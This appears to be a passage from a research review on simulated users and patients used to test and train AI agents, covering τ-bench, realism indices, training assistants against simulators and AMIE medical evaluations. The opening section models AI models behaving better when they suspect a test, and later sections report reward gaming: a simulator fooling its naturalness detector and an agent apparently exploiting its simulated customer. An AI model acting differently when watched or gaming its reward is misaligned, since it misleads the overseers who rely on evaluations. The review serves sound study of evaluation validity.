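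A small calculation shows how much the second explanation could matter. Let w be the share of runs in which a model thinks it is in a test, m_T its rate of misconduct in those runs, and m_R its rate in the others. The tester observes

m = w·m_T + (1 − w)·m_R

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects a test (m_T) and in 20% when it takes the situation to be real (m_R). If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, it will misbehave in 18.5% of all runs. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in 70% of runs, the observed rate falls by about half, to 9.5%, even though the successor would behave just as badly as the older model in situations it took to be real.

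Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test solves only part of the problem. In some of those runs the model will suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that raise no suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. Running the same scenario with and without the details that suggest a test is more informative, because it shows whether they change the model's conduct. A high rate of misconduct in imitation software is a reason for concern either way, but a low rate is better evidence about real use if it stays low when the model has little reason to suspect a test.

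## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Testing a customer-service agent requires someone to ask for a refund, answer questions and decide when to stop. In most tests, a language model now plays this customer. Earlier simulated users chose their replies using hand-written rules or statistics from recorded conversations. Two research teams tested how realistic the language-model customers are by having people do the same tasks in their place.

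### How τ-bench works

Both teams used *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built to test customer-service agents. It has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size, backlit one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no such keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The language model that plays the customer receives these instructions, but the agent doesn't. The agent has the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. It has to ask who the customer is, find the order, look for suitable replacements and make the exchange.

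When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one correct result for that task. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer asked for. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The simulated customer's replies affect how hard the reward is to earn, but the customer doesn't set the reward.

### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through an online platform. Participants read a task's instructions, played the customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then rated the agent in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 language models as the customer.

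The simulated customers differed from people in style and in how they gave information, expressed doubt and reacted to trouble. The table compares people with GPT-4o on some of the measures.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

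In one shop task, the agent asked for the customer's name and postcode, and for the order number if they had it. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", the lookup failed, and they had to try again with a username. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, including one saying it didn't remember the order number. It finished the task in three turns, while the human took eight.

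GPT-4o also exaggerated doubt. A person who wanted the same luggage set in red asked whether that was possible, while GPT-4o's simulated user wondered if it was cursed with bad luck and said it was crossing its fingers. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, instead expressed certainty too often, in 10.6% of its messages compared with 1.0% of people's.

In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human user replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the one the agent had found. This example only illustrates the difference, because the researchers counted emotional words, accusations and changes of approach across all messages, not just those that followed an agent's mistake.

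Simulated users also tend to give everything at once outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users as they asked an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts or lessons. People more often worked through a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

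The *τ-bench* agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode". The success rate with people has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 14 points, though 77.8% is the highest of 31 results and probably somewhat inflated by luck. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

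### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues average six scores into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover the differences in conversation. For each measured behaviour, such as the share of polite messages, let M be the simulator's rate and H the human one. The simulator then scores

100 · 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's 49.0% of polite messages against 15.3% for people scores about 48.

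The fifth score compares the survey answers of simulated and real customers. The sixth comes from the *calibration error*, a measure that the researchers adapted from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*. It sorts tasks into levels of difficulty and averages the gap in the agent's success rate across the levels:

calibration error = Σ_b w_b |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

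p_sim(b) and p_human(b) are the agent's success rates at level b with simulated and human customers, and w_b is that level's share of the tasks. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 51.6 | 44.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 | 67.1 |
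| Doubt and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 48.9 |
| Reaction to trouble | 93.5 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 45.3 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Agent's success (100 minus calibration error in points) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 61.7 |

The figures for people are below 100 because they come from comparing the three human groups with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator.

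Most of the gap between simulated and real users is in the conversations and the survey answers. On the agent's success, the simulators in the table come within 4 points of the human score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet equals it, with a calibration error of 8.1 points, although its index is only 60.3. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed might therefore prefer a simulator despite its low index.

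### Why better models aren't reliably better customers

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its index is 13 points lower. It does slightly better on survey answers and on the agent's success, but worse on all four parts of the conversation. Among the models tested, only OpenAI's GPT series showed a dependable link between general ability and the index.

A likely reason is that developers train these models as assistants to be clear, polite and thorough, whereas a hurried customer is often none of these. Better instruction-following can even make the imitation worse, because a model given the whole task can state every detail correctly in its first message.

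Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertainty, which had been about right at 7%, rose to 13%. Emotional messages became rarer instead of more common, and the model used even more dashes. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

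Part of that fall may be noise. Emotional messages dropped from 1.3% to 0.7%, which cuts the score for that behaviour from 100 to 70, but in 50 conversations this is a difference of very few messages. The rise in calibration error from 18 to 29 points is more worrying because it suggests that the prompt also made the agent's success rate less realistic.

### When the customer and the reward disagree

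Even a perfectly realistic simulated customer wouldn't correct a faulty reward. Zhou and colleagues found that participants judged 70.6% of the zero-reward conversations successful and a third of the full-reward conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore about as likely to call a conversation a success when the program gave it zero reward as when it gave full reward.

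The program and the participant can each misjudge whether a conversation succeeded. The program accepts only one final database, although a customer might be happy with another solution. It also gives full reward when an agent correctly refuses a request that breaks the shop's policy, which a disappointed customer may not call a success. Of the conversations that participants marked as blocked by policy, 81% earned full reward. A participant might also believe an agent's confirmation without noticing that the agent had exchanged the wrong item.

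Language models' ratings are no substitute for the participants' own. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by about 55% of the scale's range, and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It judged task completion slightly more strictly than people did.

### Hard tasks and different speakers

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator matters by keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of about 9 points could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

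The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had run every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100%.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, compared with 50% with the simulated customer. Although these overall rates are close, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

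Even a perfect simulator would produce a similar, though less extreme, result for the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so choosing tasks that failed all five runs tends to include some that can succeed. Each level also had only three tasks. The calibration error therefore includes some noise from the five simulated runs as well as any fault in the simulated customer.

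That problem affects comparisons between groups of people less, because the simulated success rates are the same for every group.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
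| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent did 11 points worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points, although one of the two groups had only 22 members. The overall difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They had recruited Black speakers of AAVE and white speakers of Standard American English, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

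Here too, prompting reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indians by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6.

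### What role-playing leaves out

The people in both studies were also acting. They had read about a keyboard and thermostat they didn't own, and they could misread or forget some of their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the gap between simulated and human success rates may therefore come from the role-playing. Real customers know which thermostat they own, so they might do better than the participants did, but they might also be angrier or give up sooner.

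Known faults in the benchmark's tasks and rewards also affect the success rates. They affect comparisons between people and simulators less, because both had the same tasks.

A larger limitation is that people talked to only one agent in each study. Zhou and colleagues repeated five of their simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators kept roughly the same order on the index, but no people talked to that agent. The studies therefore cannot show whether simulated customers rank several agents as people would, which is what a developer choosing between agents most needs to know.

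### Does giving too much away make the test easy?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulated customers make tasks easier partly by giving information too soon. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked whether each of seven simulators followed its own instructions, which included waiting for the agent to ask before giving information. It used a GPT-5.5 agent and 375 tasks from later versions of the benchmark, but didn't compare the simulators with people.

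The agent's average reward ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% when only the simulator changed. The simulated customer broke an instruction in 24.4% of the successful conversations. In one of these, a customer with a phone problem claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did.

The most common fault was giving information too early, yet it hardly affected the reward. The agent's success rate was on average 4 points *lower* in conversations with this fault, though the direction of the difference varied between simulators and types of task. So early disclosure may not explain much of the "easy mode", at least with an agent as strong as GPT-5.5. It does change what the test measures, because the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations with this fault. Departing from the customer's goal was much rarer and lowered the success rate by 51.5 points.

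The same language model wrote and applied the rules for this check. In the phone tasks, a separate check of the customer's actions found 54 conversations where the customer had skipped a required step. Of those, 23 had passed every applicable rule.

### Sounding human and giving the right result

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several ways of giving a simulated customer a personality. They reused 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, a method called PPol scored highest on a test of natural behaviour, at 0.89 out of 1. But the agent's success rate differed from its rate with humans by 34 points, compared with 21 points when the same model had no added personality. PPol's developers had optimized it for the kinds of behaviour that the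 test of natural behaviour measures, which probably raised its score.

Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, turns recorded conversations into written instructions about a customer's habits. It reduced the error to 12 points with Gemini, but it did no better than the unmodified prompt with GPT-5.4 mini and did worse than that prompt with a small Llama model.

Measures of realism also need testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested several by deliberately giving simulated users ten kinds of fault. Theirs is a different team from the one behind the User-Sim Index. The simulated users worked with an agent to make things such as web apps and designs, and some of the faulty ones pursued a different goal, approved broken work or favoured one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the faults, while three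 other sets of measures detected five or six each. This is partly because the index compares averages over many conversations, and features such as how often a user says "please" can stay normal even when the user asks for the wrong thing.

The team's own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they designed it with such faults in mind. It measures whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether they behave like real users on average, and whether each one keeps to the goals and character of the person it imitates. The team applied it to six simulators, using 351 real sessions and nine agents. The simulator from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena, came closest to the real ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. The most lifelike simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, scored higher than SimulatorArena's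 on both kinds of behaviour but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly. With nine agents, that difference could be chance, and a language model had inferred the real users' satisfaction from their messages.

### Training a model to be a user

Researchers can train a model on what users write instead of prompting an assistant to act as a customer. Earlier models trained this way sounded more natural but often strayed from the request they were given. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, added reinforcement learning to address this. Their model, UserLM-2.0, earns reward for conveying the whole request, ending the conversation at the right time, and writing messages that a detector mistakes for real ones.

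With a fixed detector, the simulator learned to exploit its reward within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled the detector. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps. Using a language model to score naturalness produced simulated users that sounded less natural than those trained with no reward for naturalness.

Language-model judges can still be useful for comparing simulations. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a language model and human labellers each picked the more faithful of two simulations of the same user. They agreed 80.5% of the time when the model's scores for the two simulations differed by one point, and 97.4% of the time when the scores differed by at least three.

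Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the request, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as repetition, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong assistant prompted to act as a user. Real conversations were valid 80.2% of the time.

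Fooling one detector out of three is a lenient test. A detector trained specifically to recognize UserLM-2.0 rated the model's conversations 9% likely to be real on average, while such detectors rated real conversations 96% likely. The model was also trained only on chats with an assistant that had no tools, so it was never trained to check whether an agent really changed a booking.

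## Do assistants trained against simulated users serve real people better?

Developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users. The assistant learns whatever earns reward with the simulated user, which may not be what helps people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same assistant with different simulated users and asking 283 people to compare the results. People liked the assistant trained against a role-playing language model no better than the untrained one. They modestly preferred the assistant trained against a model that had learned from real users' messages.

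### The training loop

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, each training conversation has a goal, such as turning a website into a PDF, which is given to the simulated user but not to the assistant. The two exchange messages for up to five rounds. Two other language models, which are also given the goal, then score the assistant's helpfulness in the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward.

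The assistant has five separate conversations from each starting point, and the training algorithm compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward for conversation i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the five conversations. The algorithm makes the assistant's replies in conversation i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors.

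The simulated user is the transition rule here, as the physics engine is for a robot arm. Let h be the conversation so far, a the assistant's reply and z the goal. The simulator U then produces the user's next message:

u ~ U(u | z, h, a)

Suppose the assistant explains how to make a PDF. A model simulating the user might thank it and leave, while a real person might ask the assistant to make the file for them. If the simulated user always leaves, the assistant gets no practice with the harder request.

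Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the simulation lemma for conversations in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. As before, the bound grows with the square of the number of turns, but linearly when the only reward comes at the end, as in Suh and colleagues' loop.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues compared four simulated users based on the same 14-billion-parameter model, keeping the initial assistant, the judges and the training algorithm the same. The simplest received a goal and instructions to act like a person. The second began with a real user's opening message and role-played from there. The third added randomly chosen personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth also began with a real message, but they had fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models.

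They first tested the trained assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and three language models that weren't involved in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant that meets more requirements wins the comparison, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant |
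|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real opening message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-playing model. Real opening messages alone accounted for 3.0 of those points, and personas added another 1.1. But in a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% of the time, which could easily be chance.

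The fine-tuned simulator's advantage also depended on the task. It was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and above 10 points in role-play and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on solving the problem, while a writing assistant has to work out what the user wants.

A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from real users. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 68.4% to 75.0%. Replacing the role-playing model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one made no significant difference. A stronger role-playing model may write more fluently without writing more like a user. That would fit the earlier finding that better models aren't reliably better at playing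 customers.

### What people preferred

In the human test, participants chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
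|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People who preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator often called it personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. They praised the assistant trained with the role-playing user for complete, tidy drafts but often found its responses stiff and full of bullet points.

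This is good evidence that the choice of simulated user can matter to real people, but it has several limits. The role-playing user in this test was the simplest version, which also wrote its own opening messages, so the 57.3% combines the benefit of real openings with that of fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The assistants also had only three billion parameters, and a much stronger one might already handle vague requests well and gain less.

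Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user, by having it write single replies within recorded conversations, but the human test didn't include it. On WildBench it met 61.0% of the requirements, almost as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any assistant trained with a role-playing user. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies within recorded conversations. In conversations of several turns with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained without a simulator. It is unknown whether people would notice that difference.

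### Testing with a different simulator

Testing an assistant only with the simulated user it was trained against may not reveal whether it does worse with other users. Suh and colleagues therefore tested each assistant with every simulator. They also added a second fine-tuned simulator, which had been trained on later conversations with other ChatGPT models and was not used to train any assistant. The table shows the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

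| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, but are about 10 points apart when tested with either fine-tuned user. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have missed the difference that real people noticed.

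But the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one when tested with either fine-tuned user, although people saw no improvement. The tasks were different, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The judges were also the same two models as in training, so the assistant may have learned to write what those judges score highly. On WildBench, with other judges, its gain was only 2.5 points. Testing an assistant with a different simulated user therefore doesn't show whether it is exploiting the judge.

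### Simulator hacking

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of simulator exploitation in training that had no judge. Its customer-service agent is rewarded for moving a database towards a known correct state, so a persuasive conversation earns nothing without the right changes. But the agent still depends on what the simulated customer tells it, so it can exploit the transition rule, which here governs how the customer responds.

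They trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, once with the customer's *temperature* at 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, the model picks the likelier one about 98% of the time at 0.1, so the customer is almost deterministic at the lower setting.

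The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward and learned faster. On τ²-bench, it also kept its high score when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on the shop tasks rose until about training step 600 or 700, then fell sharply. The agent trained at the higher temperature earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

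Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking* and suggest that the agent found phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable answers from the simulated customer. However, they infer this from the scores and show no conversation in which it happens. The agent may instead have come to rely on DeepSeek's usual way of answering and become worse at dealing with anything else. The scores alone can't distinguish this kind of poor generalization from exploitation.

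More randomness in the simulated users should help, much as domain randomization helps robots. But a higher temperature only varies what one model would say, and if the customers it simulates never lose patience, they probably won't at a higher temperature either. Zeng and colleagues propose using several different models as customers and adding interruptions and other imperfect behaviour.

Their best agent scored 79.5% overall on τ²-bench, compared with 40.7% for the untrained model. Both scores also come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and some of the improvement might disappear with a different one.

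### Nine unfamiliar users, none of them human

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a nine-billion-parameter user simulator for training agents. They first trained it on human conversations, then on a dataset in which people also recorded why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 difficult habits from that dataset, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify a request.

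One agent trained with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, and both were then tested in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from about 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 as the user to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

MIMESIS also writes a private thought before each message, and Phan and colleagues used these thoughts to train the agent. After a conversation, another model reads the thought and the user's next message and writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the agent's reply that look better in light of the note. This raised the average to 31.1. Once trained, the agent receives only the conversation, without the thoughts or notes.

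The results show that the agent didn't just adapt to the quirks of MIMESIS. But all nine test users are language models, not people. Five are general-purpose models, which tend to make cooperative customers, and the other four are specialized user simulators. If they all share a fault, such as reading every message carefully, none of these tests would reveal that an agent depends on it. Gains with new simulators don't always carry over to people. In Suh and colleagues' role-playing result, the assistant gained 12 points with simulated users it hadn't encountered before, but nothing measurable with people.

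### A customer-service test with people

In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents with people. They used PPol, the method mentioned earlier for giving simulated customers more natural personalities. PPol repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas and keeps the versions whose customers behave more like real customers and cover more of the variety among them.

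They fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter agent to imitate successful conversations, without reinforcement learning. One copy learned only from conversations with the standard simulated customer, and the other from a mixture that included PPol's customers. Then 36 people had 239 chats with the two agents without knowing which was which. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the other.

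These results point in the same direction as Suh and colleagues' but are less certain. If the two agents had about 120 chats each, the standard error of the 6.9-point difference in success is about 6 points. Chopra and colleagues also report that one agent's odds of success were twice the other's when compared within each task, which allows for differences in difficulty. The participants weren't entirely natural customers, because a language model suggested what they might say next. The study compared two trained agents, so it doesn't show how much either had improved over the original.

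### What makes a good simulated user?

Human judges took PPol's simulated customers for people in 80.4% of cases, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated customer. Yet in Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison, PPol's customers made an agent's success rate less realistic. Simulated customers can resemble people closely in features that are easy to recognize, such as short messages and typing errors, but poorly in those that decide whether the agent succeeds.

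Phan and colleagues therefore also look at difficulty, meaning whether an agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers on τ-bench, and with 82–84% when leading general-purpose models played the customer. Specialized simulators came within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues had already measured the same 63.6% with people and a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier simulated customers.

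Simulated users can also be as difficult as real ones for the wrong reasons. One simulated customer might lower an agent's success rate by forgetting an order number, and another by asking for things the shop doesn't sell. An agent could have the same success rate with both but learn very different behavior from each.

Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by its benefit, meaning how well people rate the assistant trained with it. This is the most direct measure if the purpose is training, but it requires a separate training run and a study with people for each simulator. The result also depends on the assistant, the judges and the tasks, and it doesn't show which part of the simulator to improve.

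A simulator can be useful in training without having learned from people. Wang and colleagues trained a small assistant to edit documents, rewarding it for how closely the final text matched a target. After training with a simple role-playing user, its editing score fell from 32.2 to 26.1, although the same kind of training improved its mathematics score from 82.3% to 89.3%. With a fine-tuned simulated user, which had learned from a larger language model playing the user rather than from people, the scores rose to 34.6 and 91.5%.

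How much a simulator helps in training is also a poor guide to whether it is suitable for grading. An unusually difficult simulated customer may be good practice for an agent but make its success rate look too low. Phan and colleagues recommend measuring both how closely a simulator resembles people and how well agents trained on it do with other users, though their own evidence on the second measure comes from simulated users.

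A simulator's benefit may also not last as the assistant improves. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to older ChatGPT models, and a new assistant may lead conversations in directions those people never encountered. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, much as Janner and colleagues did with learned models of physics. But an assistant trained that way might not learn to ask a question whose answer helps only several turns later. The alternative is to record real people talking to the new assistant and retrain the simulator, which requires much of the data collection that simulation is meant to avoid.

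## How are actors and language models used as patients to test medical dialogue agents?

Medical schools have long used *standardized patients*, people (often actors) trained to portray a clinical case in the same way for every student or doctor. Google has used them to compare its medical agent AMIE with practising doctors, and in three studies AMIE did at least as well on most measures. Many developers now have a language model play the patient instead, which is cheaper. These simulated patients tend to talk too much, and those portraying depression recover too quickly.

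### The structured clinical examination

A written exam can test whether a student knows the signs of heart failure, but not whether the student would think to ask a breathless patient about them. Written exams don't reliably predict clinical competence, as Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. Standardized patients, usually actors trained to play a case, let students practise interviews without putting anyone at risk and let examiners give every candidate the same case.

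The usual format is the *Objective Structured Clinical Examination* (OSCE), in which each station simulates a clinical situation. There are often 8 to 12 stations, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025). Examiners often combine a checklist for the particular case, which might give a point for asking about current medication, with general ratings of qualities such as empathy. The actor determines what the candidate hears next, and so supplies the transitions, while the examiner's form supplies the reward.

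### AMIE and doctors in a text chat

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model agent that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in India and Canada on 159 cases. Twenty medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of structured examinations played the patients. For each case, the actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The actors didn't know which was which, and both AMIE and the doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

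After each chat, AMIE or the doctor ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and recommended tests and treatment. The actor rated the chat on 26 scales, such as whether the interviewer was polite and addressed their concerns. Three specialists, who knew the correct diagnosis but not whether the interviewer was AMIE or the doctor, rated the chat and the recommendations on 32 scales.

AMIE did significantly better than the doctors on 30 of the 32 scales rated by specialists and 25 of the 26 rated by actors. The differences were not significant for recommending escalation, avoiding made-up information, or acknowledging mistakes. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. Its lists of diagnoses were longer than the doctors', which averaged 5.4, so they had more chances to include the right one, but AMIE was ahead even when only the first diagnosis counted.

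Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats. It diagnosed about as accurately from these as from its own chats, so AMIE and the doctors seem to have obtained equally useful information, which AMIE interpreted better. Alternatively, the actors may have answered so readily that the test couldn't separate good interviewers from average ones.

The actors' performances seem to have been consistent. Actors in both countries played 40 of the cases, and neither AMIE nor the doctors diagnosed them significantly more accurately in one country than in the other. The choice of cases is a bigger concern, because only ten were mainly about patients with no new condition to worry about, whereas much of a primary care doctor's work is ruling disease out. An agent that suspected disease too readily would therefore score only slightly worse on this test.

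### Three visits with the same patient

Most structured examinations end after one conversation, but treating a patient often takes several. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) tested a later version of AMIE on 100 cases with three visits each. The study again used text chat, with 21 doctors and 21 actors. AMIE and the doctors could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines.

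Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the doctors. The difference was not significant at later visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were more often precise enough than the doctors' at all three visits (94% against 67% at the first, and 91% against 70% at the third). In a separate set of ratings, specialists and actors preferred AMIE in a median of 42% of cases and the doctors in 8%, and about half of the comparisons were ties.

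The cases came with reference plans based on the guidelines, and several of the scales measured agreement with guidelines. This favours an agent that can read hundreds of pages during a consultation, though real patients might benefit from that ability too. The case file also fixed the patient's condition at every visit in advance, including the response to treatment, so prescribing the wrong drug could lower a doctor's rating but couldn't make the patient sicker at the next visit. The study therefore tested whether AMIE could adjust a plan to new information, but not whether its plans would make patients better.

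### What the doctors couldn't see or hear

In a text chat, a doctor can't hear a patient's laboured breathing, see them wince or reassure them by tone of voice. The doctors in Tu and colleagues' study had only two practice sessions with the chat system, while AMIE was designed for text. AMIE also wrote longer, more structured replies, which may have made it seem more careful.

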